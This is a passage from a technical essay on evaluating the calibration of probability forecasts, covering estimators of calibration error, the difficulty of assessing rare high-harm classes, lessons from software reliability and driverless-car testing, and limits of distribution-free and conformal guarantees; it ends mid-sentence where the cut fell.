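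V-ECE, the method of Berta and colleagues, avoids bins. Suppose an evaluator knew, for each forecast, whether the true frequency is above or below it. The evaluator could then average outcome minus forecast where the frequency is above, and forecast minus outcome where it is below, and the result would equal the true ECE on average. V-ECE learns these directions from four fifths of the test data, applies them to the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every case has been held out once. A wrong direction can only lower the expected result, so on average the estimate is no higher than the true ECE. Binned ECE, in contrast, sets each bin's direction using the same outcomes it then averages, so it always counts noise as error.

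Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 classifiers for yes-or-no questions. They drew new outcomes from known probabilities so that they could calculate the true error. Most of the estimators that fit and evaluate on the same cases overestimated the error in more than two thirds of the trials, while versions of V-ECE did so in at most about a third. The median V-ECE estimate of plain ECE was 84% of the true value. Some of the upward-biased estimators ranked models by plain ECE more accurately than V-ECE did, since an overestimate common to all models doesn't change their order.

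An estimate that tends to be too low is useful for showing that a model is miscalibrated. It cannot certify that a model is well calibrated, because a low value may only mean that the method missed the error. The impossibility theorem rules out useful upper bounds on the error but not lower ones, so this is the best we can expect.

### Measures that replace ECE

Other researchers change the quantity itself. Błasiok and colleagues define the distance from calibration as the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated:

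dCE(f) = inf E|f(X) − g(X)|, over all perfectly calibrated g.

The tilted forecaster above is very close to the calibrated constant 0.5, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.0025. This distance changes continuously with the forecasts, and distribution-free upper bounds for it can come close to zero. Its limitation is that it depends on which forecasters are possible given X, whereas most calibration measures use only the forecasts and outcomes. Błasiok and colleagues prove that such measures can determine the distance only up to a quadratic gap.

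One that achieves this is the smooth calibration error. It takes the largest value of E[w(f(X))(Y − f(X))] over all weightings w that stay between −1 and 1 and change no faster than the forecast does. Neighbouring forecasts thus get nearly the same weight, and their errors are pooled. Rossellini and colleagues quote the relation between the two measures as

dCE²/8 ≤ smooth calibration error ≤ 2 · dCE.

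A smooth calibration error of 0.005 is therefore compatible with a distance anywhere between 0.0025 and 0.2.

Forecasts a small distance from calibration can also lead to bad decisions. Rossellini and colleagues describe an event that happens 75% of the time. The forecaster says 0.74 whenever the event is certain and 0.76 whenever it is impossible. These forecasts are within 0.01 of the calibrated constant 0.75, but a user who acts at 0.75 or above will act only when the event is impossible. The ECE is large in this case, at 0.385. They also show that, for decisions with a threshold, reinterpreting the forecasts can reduce the expected loss by at most the ECE.

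They propose the cutoff calibration error to keep most of this protection in a measure that evaluators can estimate:

sup over intervals I of | E[(Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) ∈ I}] |,

where 1{…} is 1 if the forecast lies in the interval and 0 otherwise. If it is small, no monotone reinterpretation of the forecasts, meaning one that never reverses direction as the forecast rises, can reduce the loss by more than twice its value. Giving up the other reinterpretations costs little in practice, since nobody would take an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20% and 50%. The published guarantee on the estimate is loose, however. With 10,000 questions it allows an error of 0.22.

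The estimated cutoff error is calculated from a running total of outcome minus forecast, with the cases sorted by forecast and the total divided by the number of cases. For a calibrated forecaster, this total stays near zero. A long rise means the forecasts in that range were too low. The estimate is the largest difference between any two values of the total. It belongs to a family of cumulative-difference statistics, none of which uses bins. Some of the others report the total's greatest distance from zero instead.

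The following table applies these measures to the two awkward forecasters. The upper limits come from the inequalities above.

| Measure | Forecasts tilted from 0.495 to 0.505 | 0.74 if certain, 0.76 if impossible |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.50 | 0.385 |
| Binned ECE, ten equal bins | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| Distance from calibration | at most 0.0025 | at most 0.01 |
| Smooth calibration error | at most 0.005 | at most 0.02 |
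| Cutoff calibration error | 0.25 | 0.195 |

The second forecaster would ruin the decisions of a system that blocks actions above a probability threshold. For such a system, the cutoff error is a better guide than the distance from calibration.

Logit-smoothed ECE adds a little random noise to each forecast on the log-odds scale and takes the ECE of the result. The noise blends neighbouring forecasts, so the measure changes continuously and is easy to estimate. However, it measures the calibration error of the noisy forecasts, not the original ones. Chidambaram and colleagues, who introduced the measure, do not claim that it is better than the alternatives, and they use it mainly to check whether the flaws of ECE matter in practice.

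### Do these problems arise with real models?

Chidambaram and colleagues computed binned ECE for pretrained image classifiers, using from 1 to 100 bins, and compared it with logit-smoothed ECE at corresponding noise levels. For three networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images, binned ECE hardly changed with the number of bins and stayed close to the smoothed version. The same network ranked as best calibrated throughout. Results were similar for a wider range of architectures on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that noise in the data and in training keeps real models away from the cases that cause trouble for binned ECE, although they note that their evaluation is far from comprehensive.

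This is good evidence that the oscillation between 0 and 0.5 is rare, but weaker evidence about ECE in general. These test sets contain at least 10,000 images, which makes the noise floor low, and we can infer little from them about a benchmark of 300 questions. On CIFAR, even a single bin gave nearly the same value as a hundred, which suggests that the errors were mostly in the same direction and binning had little to cancel. Binned and smoothed ECE also both blend neighbouring forecasts, so they could give similar values while missing the same fine-grained errors. It is usually reasonable to assume that a model's accuracy does not change sharply between confidences of 0.701 and 0.702, but evaluators should state that assumption, because the theorem shows that the test data cannot replace it.

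Even with unlimited questions, an evaluator would learn only an average from ECE. An ECE of exactly 0.01 could mean that every forecast is off by one percentage point, or that one forecast in 50 is off by 50 points and the rest are perfect. The cutoff error is based on the worst interval, but it also weights each gap by the share of forecasts in the interval. A cutoff error of 0.01 therefore allows a gap of 50 points in an interval that holds 2% of the forecasts.

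## How wrong can a model be on rare questions while its average looks good?

Suppose a model judges a million proposed actions and assigns a 1% chance of harm to 100,000 of them. Of these, 99,900 are routine, and 0.96% of the routine actions lead to harm. The other 100 belong to a rare class, perhaps experiments with an unfamiliar kind of pathogen, and 40% of them lead to harm.

| Actions given "1%" | Number | True rate of harm | Harms forecast | Harms that happen |
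|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99,900 | 0.96% | 999 | 960 |
| Rare class | 100 | 40% | 1 | 40 |
| All | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The model is perfectly calibrated at 1%, even though its answer for the rare class is forty times too low. The errors cancel as they did in the earlier examples, but here the routine group is much larger than the rare one. An overestimate of 0.04 percentage points on the routine actions, which nobody would notice or mind, therefore offsets an underestimate of 39 points in the rare class.

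Even without cancellation, the rare class could hardly affect the score. Let s be its share of all the questions, and d the average gap within the class between stated probability and true rate. For each stated probability, ECE adds up the errors inside and outside the class and takes the absolute value of the total. The absolute value of a sum is never greater than the sum of the absolute values, so the class can add at most

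s × d

to the ECE. In the example this is 0.0001 × 0.39 = 0.000039. If the routine actions had a true rate of exactly 1%, the class would add this full amount, and an otherwise perfect score rounded to three decimal places would still be 0.000. Chance alone would be expected to add about 0.000025 from the 100,000 answers of 1%, even if all of them were right. The Brier score is no more sensitive. Correcting the model's answer from 1% to 40% for the whole class would improve it by s × d², or about 0.000015.

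### Small probabilities and large costs

ECE measures the difference between predicted and actual probabilities, but when both are small, their ratio often matters more. If a model put the probability of harm at 0.01% on every question when the true rate was 1%, harm would be a hundred times as common as predicted, but the model's ECE would be 0.0099, which would normally be considered excellent. Its Brier score would be only 1% worse than that of a model that correctly predicted 1%. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, penalizes the error much more. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, and its average would rise from 0.056 to 0.092.

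In this case there is plenty of data, and only the choice of measure hides the error. Among 1,000 answers that put the probability of harm at 0.01%, we should expect 0.1 harms if the answers are right and ten if the true rate is 1%. An evaluator who compared the number of harms with the number forecast would notice the error.

Frequency is also a poor guide to which errors matter. Suppose a routine harm does 1 unit of damage and a harm from the rare class does 1,000. An operator who multiplies these amounts by the stated probabilities will expect the 100,000 actions to do 999 + 1,000, or about 2,000, units of damage. The actual damage will be about 960 + 40,000, or 41,000 units, and 98% of it will come from the rare class, which makes up one action in a thousand. The model's perfect calibration at 1% ensures that the number of harms matches the forecast, but the total damage may not match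 if the model makes its worst errors on the actions that can do the most damage.

The same error leads to bad decisions. Suppose a guardrail, a check that blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high, causes a loss of 20 units whenever it blocks an action. For an action in the rare class, the stated 1% risk implies an expected loss of 10 units, so the guardrail allows the action even though its true expected loss is 400 units.

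Maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, can also miss errors on a rare class, even though it counts a bin with few cases as much as a crowded one. In the example it would still be zero at 1%, because the rare class shares that answer with 99,900 routine actions. The metric would help if the model gave the class its own number, such as 2%, and the evaluator gave that number its own bin. But a test of ordinary size would put few cases in that bin, or none, and bins with few cases have large gaps by chance. Taking the maximum over many such bins would therefore mostly measure chance, while ignoring them would mean ignoring the rare classes too.

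### How many cases it takes

A randomly drawn question has a one in 10,000 chance of belonging to the rare class. A test of 1,000 random questions therefore has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none from that class, in which case it provides no information about the class. A test needs about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including even one.

An evaluator who has some cases from the class and looks at them separately can expose the model's error fairly easily. If the true rate is 40%, there is a 95% chance that at least two of ten cases will end in harm. If the rate really is 1%, that chance is 0.4%.

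It takes far more evidence to show that a class is safe. Suppose that n independent cases from the class all end without harm. If the true rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 cases. Since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, the answer for any small rate p is about 3/p, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. Random sampling would need about three million questions to supply 299 cases, so even the whole million in the example would not be enough.

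| Goal | Cases from the class | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of including at least one case | 1 | 30,000 |
| A 95% chance of at least two harms if the true rate is 40% | 10 | 100,000 |
| Show that the rate is below 1%, if no harm occurs | 299 | 3 million |
| Show that the rate is below 1%, if one harm occurs | 473 | 4.7 million |
| Show that the rate is below 0.01%, if no harm occurs | 30,000 | 300 million |

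A class can also be safe enough and still fail. If its true rate of harm is 0.96%, below the limit, it has only about a 6% chance of getting through 299 cases without harm. To have a 95% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be at most 0.017%, nearly sixty times lower than the limit.

Evaluators also need to know the outcome of each case, but they cannot carry out dangerous proposals to observe it, so they may have to rely on expert judgement. If experts wrongly label one harmless case in a hundred as harmful, they will report about three harms in 299 cases even when the true rate is zero.

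Everyday use gives little warning either, because most actions end well even in the rare class. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "calibration debt" for a growing mismatch between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. They argue that satisfactory routine use can increase this debt, while severe failures may be too rare to correct it.

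### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers of safety-critical systems have faced the same problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, it would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. A test with acceptable error rates would need three failures, which would take 342 years.

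Butler and Finelli also examined shortcuts, including reliability growth models, which track how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and extrapolate the trend. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted line, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

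Testing faster than real time helps if the system handles few inputs. For a system that receives one input a day and can process it in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Flight control software receives about ten inputs a second, so it gains nothing. A model that answers questions is closer to the first system, since it can answer thousands of test questions in a day. But as Butler and Finelli point out, testers must also determine whether each output is correct, and for questions about harm, that will probably take the most time.

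Redundancy doesn't remove the need for extensive testing, because its benefit depends on whether the systems fail independently. If three programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and do so independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Developers make a similar assumption when they combine several AI models and expect that they won't all miss the same rare danger. Confirming that assumption would take at least as much testing as confirming that a single system is extremely reliable. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability we can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

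Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made the same calculation for driverless cars. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. By the same formula, estimating a 1% rate of harm in the rare class to within 20% would take about 9,600 cases, or 96 million random questions.

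Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves when Kalra and Paddock wrote. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the fleet of Waymo, Google's sister company, passed 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026. In *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, Loupia (2026) reports a total of 271 million by September. The fleet has taken a decade to approach the minimum distance and carried passengers while doing so, so the evidence about deaths is arriving after the cars' release.

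Evidence about more frequent outcomes came much sooner. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a comparison after 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower than the human rate. An independent study covered by TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. These results make it plausible that the cars also cause fewer deaths, but this assumes that whatever prevents ordinary crashes also prevents deadly ones. Similarly, a good calibration score on routine actions is informative about the rare class only if the model's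 errors are similar in both.

### Judging forecasters by the disasters that happened

Random tests contain few disasters, but scoring forecasters only on the disasters that happened rewards false alarms, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows. If we score only the 1,000 harms in the example, a forecaster who says 100% for every action gets a perfect Brier score. A forecaster who always states the true rate scores badly, because they said 0.96% before 960 of the harms.

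Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a simulation in which each outcome has a predictable part and an unpredictable part. The perfect forecaster forecasts exactly the predictable part. An "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of those forecasts, although the outcomes have a standard deviation of only 1. Over 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Among roughly the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. The effect is strongest when events are hard to predict. If the predictable part accounts for nearly all the variation, the perfect forecaster has the lower error even among the extreme outcomes.

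Giving harmful outcomes extra weight, instead of scoring them alone, also distorts the incentives. Suppose an evaluator multiplies the Brier score by 99 whenever harm occurs. A forecaster who believes that the risk is 1% and states q then has an expected score of

99 × 0.01 × (1 − q)² + 0.99 × q²,

which is lowest at q = 0.5. The forecaster does best by saying 50%.

The trouble comes from selecting or weighting cases by their outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If the managers check the forecasts only after such days, they will find them too low, even if the forecaster is calibrated. Lerch and colleagues note that sorting cases by the forecast causes no such problem, and the same is true of sorting by any other feature the evaluator could have known before the outcome. Incident reports are therefore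 still useful as long as someone also counts the cases without harm. In this section's example, 4% of the harms came from a class that received 0.1% of the 1% answers, which is good evidence that the model underestimates the risk there.

For forecasts of a quantity, such as the number of deaths in an accident, some proper scores can emphasise extremes. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for the outcome lying below each possible threshold. An evaluator can give high thresholds more weight, and the score remains proper because the weights do not depend on what happened. In the simulation, this weighting put the perfect forecaster back in first place. However, weighting adds no extreme observations to the sample, and it did not make it easier to tell a correct forecast from a slightly wrong one. When Lerch and colleagues compared tests on samples with about five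 expected observations in the tail, the ordinary logarithmic score did at least as well as the weighted scores.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove a limit that applies to every proper score with finite expected values. Let G be the true distribution of deaths, and let F be a distribution that gives far more probability to enormous numbers. A forecaster announces a mixture, with weight λ on F and 1 − λ on G. However small λ is, F determines how quickly the probabilities in the mixture's tail fall, so the forecaster is badly wrong about the most extreme events. But the expected score is worse than the best possible one by at most

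λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)],

where S(A, B) is the expected score of forecast A when the outcomes follow B. The bracket does not depend on λ, so a small enough λ makes the penalty as small as we like. A similar argument covers the more dangerous mistake of leaving out a heavy tail that really exists. The result is a relative of the share-times-gap bound, with λ as the share.

The theorem concerns the far end of the tail, and Brehmer and Strokorb suggest that practical decisions may depend on less extreme quantities that are easier to score, such as a high quantile or the average loss beyond it. But *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that evaluating rare events can require large samples even with such scores.

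### Oversampling and importance weighting

An evaluator who can recognise the rare class can collect 299 cases directly instead of sampling three million random questions. This is by far the most effective way to address the problem, but someone must have thought of the class beforehand, so it can't be used for novel questions. The collected cases must also resemble those that users will submit. If experts write the test questions, they will tend to write about dangers they already understand, and the resulting bound will apply only to questions of that sort.

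The evaluator must also choose cases by their content, not their outcomes. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, and the model gave each a 1% chance of harm. The observed frequency of harm will be 50%, so the model's estimates will seem 49 points too low even if every answer was right. This can easily happen when developers build a safety benchmark by collecting known incidents and adding an equal number of harmless examples. They can correct for it if they know how common harm is among actions given the same estimate in actual use.

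Importance weighting adjusts for a test whose mix of questions differs from the mix in use. It weights each question by its class's share of questions in use divided by that class's share of the test. If a rare class makes up 0.01% of questions in use but half the test, each of its questions gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and each routine question a weight of about 2. The weighted average is then correct for the mix in use, but the rare class again has almost no effect on it, so the evaluator should report that class's result separately. Weights that reflect the stakes can also give the class more influence on the average, provided the evaluator sets them before knowing the outcomes.

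Weighting can also go the other way, when a class that was rare in the test becomes common in use. If the class grows to 10% of all questions but a random test of 10,000 has only one case from it, that case gets a weight of 1,000 and determines a tenth of the result. The effective sample size, by the usual formula (Σw)²/Σw², falls to about 99. If the test has no case from the class, weighting cannot correct for the gap. Importance weighting thus assumes that every class in use also appears in the test, that the evaluator knows each class's share in both settings, and that the risk of harm for a given question is the same in both.

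### Extrapolating from the tail

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They note that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. Their method starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. This probability can be measured even when it is so small that a single answer would almost certainly be harmless.

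The method looks at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. Each probability p becomes a score ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that in many cases the fraction of queries with a score above ψ will follow

log(fraction) ≈ aψ + b

for high scores. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. For example, suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.0001 and the top 0.1% at least 0.001. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, here 3/4. The top 0.01% would then have probabilities of at least 0.006 and the top 0.001% at least 0.02. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries could therefore expect the worst of 100,000 to produce the unwanted behaviour about once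 in fifty attempts.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. This improves on assuming that a behaviour won't occur because it didn't occur in the test, but an average error of a factor of 50 is still large for a safety decision.

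Extrapolation assumes that the trend among the ten highest scores continues beyond the test. If a class makes up one query in 10,000, a test of 1,000 queries will most likely contain none of it, and the line will describe only the more common classes. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, and they acknowledge that adversaries may adapt. Their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests, but a deployment of a billion queries is a million times larger than a test of 1,000. Butler and Finelli's objection to reliability growth models applies here too, since a model that is accurate for moderately rare failures may not be accurate for extremely rare ones.

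This method is also harder to use for calibration because the error of a risk estimate depends on the true risk, which sampling from the model does not reveal. Developers can measure an elicitation probability, by contrast, by running the model repeatedly or reading off the probabilities it assigns to a particular answer. The method could still help estimate how badly the model might underestimate known kinds of danger. Given a large, representative collection of actions already known to be dangerous, developers could record the risk that the model states for each one and extrapolate how low the lowest estimate would be in a much larger collection.

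Developers can also search for failures, such as by optimising the wording of a proposal until the model calls a dangerous action safe. As Jones and colleagues note, such a search may find failures too rare to matter in practice, or miss important ones because it covers the wrong cases. If the model gives a dangerous action a 0.01% risk, that failure is worth fixing, but because the search selected the case for its error, developers can't use it to estimate how often users will encounter other failures.

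## Can calibration be guaranteed for each single question?

The tests described so far all produce results about collections of questions, but a user has to decide about one. There are several requirements that a forecaster could meet, each stricter than the last:

1. Correct on average: the mean forecast equals the base rate, E[f(X)] = E[Y].
2. Calibrated: E[Y | f(X) = v] = v for every v that the forecaster uses.
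3. Calibrated within groups: E[Y | f(X) = v, X in G] = v for every group G on a list that covers all cases. (Multicalibration, the subject of the next section, is a requirement of this kind.)
4. Correct for each case: f(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) for every x.

Each requirement implies the ones above it in the list. A forecaster that is right about every single case is right about any collection of cases with the same forecast, within a group or overall, because the errors it averages are all zero. None of the implications runs the other way. Suppose that four programs estimate the probability that an experiment will fail, and that the four kinds of experiment in this table are equally common:

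| | Chemistry, new lab | Chemistry, experienced lab | Biology, new lab | Biology, experienced lab | Strictest requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% | |
| Program A | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | Correct on average |
| Program B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Calibrated |
| Program C | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% | Calibrated within each field |
| Program D | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% | Correct for each case |

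Program A's forecasts average 50%, which matches the base rate, but only 70% of the experiments it gives an 80% chance of failure actually fail. Program B is calibrated overall, but its forecasts are 20 points too low for chemistry and 20 points too high for biology. Program C's forecasts are right on average within each field, but 20 points off for every kind of experiment.

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) prove in *Distribution-free binary classification* that a forecaster is calibrated exactly when the cases can be sorted into groups so that each forecast equals the frequency of the event in its group. Program B uses a single group and Program C uses two. Calibration therefore ensures that a forecast is right about some group containing the user's case, but that group may be too broad to help with the decision.

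### Two worlds that produce the same data

No finite test can certify the fourth requirement without assumptions, as a comparison of two imaginary worlds shows. In the open world, a fair coin flip decides whether the answer to a question is "yes" or "no" only when someone asks it. In the fixed world, someone flipped a fair coin for every possible question long ago and wrote down the results. The probability of "yes" for each question is therefore 50% in the open world, and either 0% or 100% in the fixed world.

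An evaluator now asks 1,000 different questions.

1. In the open world, every possible sequence of 1,000 answers is equally likely.
2. The same is true in the fixed world, as far as the evaluator can tell, because the evaluator has not seen the coin flips.
3. Only a repeated question could reveal the difference. Its answer would always stay the same in the fixed world, and would change half the time in the open one. Without repeats, the data look the same in both worlds.
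4. Any procedure that turns the data into an interval for the next question's probability will therefore behave the same way in both.
5. In the fixed world, a valid 95% interval has to contain the answer itself, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. It must then do so in the open world too, where the correct probability is 50% and an ideal interval would contain nothing else.

Running an AI model many times on one question produces many forecasts, but the question still has only one outcome, so the extra runs don't supply the missing repeats.

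Barber (2020) makes the argument rigorous in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* The proof draws the questions from a long finite list, the same technique that rules out a useful upper bound on ECE. More data does not help, because the list can always be made longer.

The fixed world is only one of many that the evaluator cannot exclude. If 1% of actions lead to harm, the data are also compatible with a world where 5% of actions carry a 20% risk and the rest carry none. Barber calculates how wide a distribution-free interval must be on average to allow for all such worlds. When every case has the same true probability, the minimum widths are:

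| True probability | 95% interval | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95 points | 99 points |
| 10% | 75 points | 95 points |
| 1% | 10 points | 50 points |

These widths do not shrink as the test grows. Barber also constructs a procedure that comes close to these widths with enough data, if some method can learn the underlying probabilities.

Even these wide intervals guarantee less than they seem to, because Barber requires them to be right only on average over new cases. If the overall risk is known to be 1%, at most 5% of actions can have a risk above 20% without pushing the average over 1%. The interval from 0 to 20% can therefore be used for every action and still count as a valid 95% interval, even though any actions it is wrong about are the most dangerous ones.

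Gupta and colleagues show what remains possible for yes-or-no outcomes. If the forecaster's output covers a continuous range, a distribution-free 95% interval for E[Y | f(X)] must have an average width of at least 45 points for some distributions, however large the sample. With a fixed set of K bins, however, the following bound holds for all of them at once with probability 1 − α:

|true frequency − oₖ| ≤ √(2oₖ(1 − oₖ) ln(3K/α) / nₖ) + 3 ln(3K/α) / nₖ.

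Suppose that one of ten bins contains 10,000 test cases, and 1% of them ended in harm. With 95% confidence, the bin's true rate of harm is then within about 0.55 percentage points of 1%. This bound is more useful than a bound on ECE, which averages over bins, because it applies to whichever bin the user's question falls into. But it still covers only the average risk within that bin, which may include a rare class of questions with a 40% risk.

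### Conformal prediction and its average guarantee

Instead of a probability, a program could provide a set of outcomes that very likely contains the true one. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for constructing such sets from any model, however poor. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who tells a patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The simplest version works as follows:

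1. Fit a model on one part of the data.
2. Measure its error on each of the remaining cases, say 99 patients.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest as the margin.
4. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus that margin.

If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99, their error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the margin. This holds for a distribution of any shape, provided the order of the cases carries no information, a condition called exchangeability.

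The 90% is an average over patients. Barber and colleagues point out that a doctor's 95% ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older ones. Lei and Wasserman (2012) show in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* how a similar pattern can arise from a search for the smallest sets. In their example, the input and outcome are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, so the best range is the same for every input. But the smallest region that contains 90% of the cases is a disc. A method that used the disc would still meet the average guarantee, but its ranges would be needlessly wide for typical inputs and too narrow for unusual ones. For the most extreme 3% of inputs, the range would be empty.

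Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman prove that no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage for each input x separately under every distribution, unless inputs repeat. When the outcome is a number, a method with this guarantee must give a range of infinite expected length. When the outcome is yes or no, its prediction set must include each answer at least 95% of the time, and so both answers at least 90% of the time.

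Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose a method has 95% coverage for every input under every distribution. Let x be an input that practically never occurs, and let y be any outcome, however absurd. If we alter the source of the data so that one case in a billion is exactly x with outcome y, then the outcome for x is almost always y, and the method must include y in its set for x at least 95% of the time. But a sample of 10,000 cases has at most a one in 100,000 chance of containing the added case, so the method must behave almost identically on the original source. Making the added case rarer removes the remaining difference. The method must therefore include every conceivable y at least 95% of the time, even when the real distribution is simple, because it has to cover exceptions too rare to appear in the data.

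### Guarantees for every large group

Barber and colleagues examine a compromise that requires 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to miss at most 0.05 × δ of all cases. The misses then cannot exceed 5% of any such group, even if they all fall in it. For groups of at least 10%, this means using 99.5% ranges for everyone. The researchers prove that no distribution-free method can do substantially better. The reason is again the fixed world, where the description of a case determines its outcome. Somebody could then define a group that contains all of the method's misses, and the data could not rule this out.

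The rare class in the previous section has a share of one in 10,000, so the crude method would need ranges with 99.9995% coverage. At that coverage, conformal prediction would return an infinitely wide range if it had fewer than about 200,000 cases to set the margin.

The guarantee becomes achievable when the list of groups is limited. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of the list by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. If each case is described by d numbers and each group contains all cases within some distance of a central one, the VC dimension is d + 1. Their method works well when the VC dimension is far below δn/log² n. For a slightly stronger form of the guarantee, no method beats the crude one once d reaches 2n + 1. For example, if a program represents each question by 4,096 numbers, a sample of 2,000 questions is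 too small for any method to beat the crude one on this stronger form.

Calibration is easier to guarantee for each group in a short list of separate groups. Vovk describes a predictor with an advertised error rate of 5% that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, and fixes the imbalance by setting the margin separately for each category. The categories can also depend on the outcome. A safety evaluator could require that the prediction set include "harm" for 95% of the actions that really lead to harm. That takes at least 19 known harmful cases, since with fewer the method would include "harm" for every action. But the 95% is an average over harmful actions, most of which may be of familiar kinds, so the rate could be lower for unfamiliar ones.

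Conformal sets also distinguish poorly between small risks. At 95% confidence, the set "no harm" is correct often enough whether an action's risk of harm is 4% or 0.01%, so it cannot replace a probability.

### What assumptions can restore

The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) lists three exceptions to the impossibility result. An exact guarantee for each case is possible if the true distribution is known, if someone is willing to postulate one, as in Bayesian statistics, or if the same input keeps recurring. A weaker assumption, that similar cases have similar probabilities, is often enough to learn individual probabilities approximately, because neighbouring cases can then stand in for repeats of the same input. Lei and Wasserman use this idea to build prediction ranges that are valid within small regions of inputs at any sample size. Under regularity conditions on the distribution,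 these ranges also approach validity for each single input as the data grow.

The number of cases needed depends on how much the evaluator assumes. Barber gives the typical error of a method that averages over nearest neighbours as about n^(−1/(2+d)) when probabilities change at a limited rate, where n is the number of cases and d is how many numbers describe each case. Leaving out constant factors, an average error of 10 points then takes about 1,000 cases if one number describes each case, but a trillion if ten numbers do. Under a stronger smoothness assumption, ten numbers take about ten million cases. If the probabilities follow a logistic curve, a thousand may be enough. The evaluator also needs fewer cases if they vary in only a few of the ten possible directions.

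For this reason, the impossibility theorems are hard to accept as a general argument against learning. Hardly anybody believes that a coin flip decided each answer independently of all similar ones, and every successful use of machine learning depends on regularities that would be missing if it had. But the evaluator has to assume how smooth the true function is and cannot determine this from the data. Barber cites a 1997 result by Mark Low on intervals at a given point. An interval that remains valid for rough functions cannot become as narrow as smoothness would allow, even if the true function is smooth.

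Smoothness also helps least with novel questions. If probabilities change by at most L per unit of distance, the probability for a case at distance r from the nearest data point could differ from that point's by as much as L × r, which may cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The measure of distance is a further assumption. Two laboratory proposals that differ only in the name of a virus may be almost identical by a program's measure but carry very different risks.

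Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès take another route in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), which leaves the distribution unrestricted but narrows the guarantee. As *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) explains, researchers can partly avoid the impossibility result by requiring

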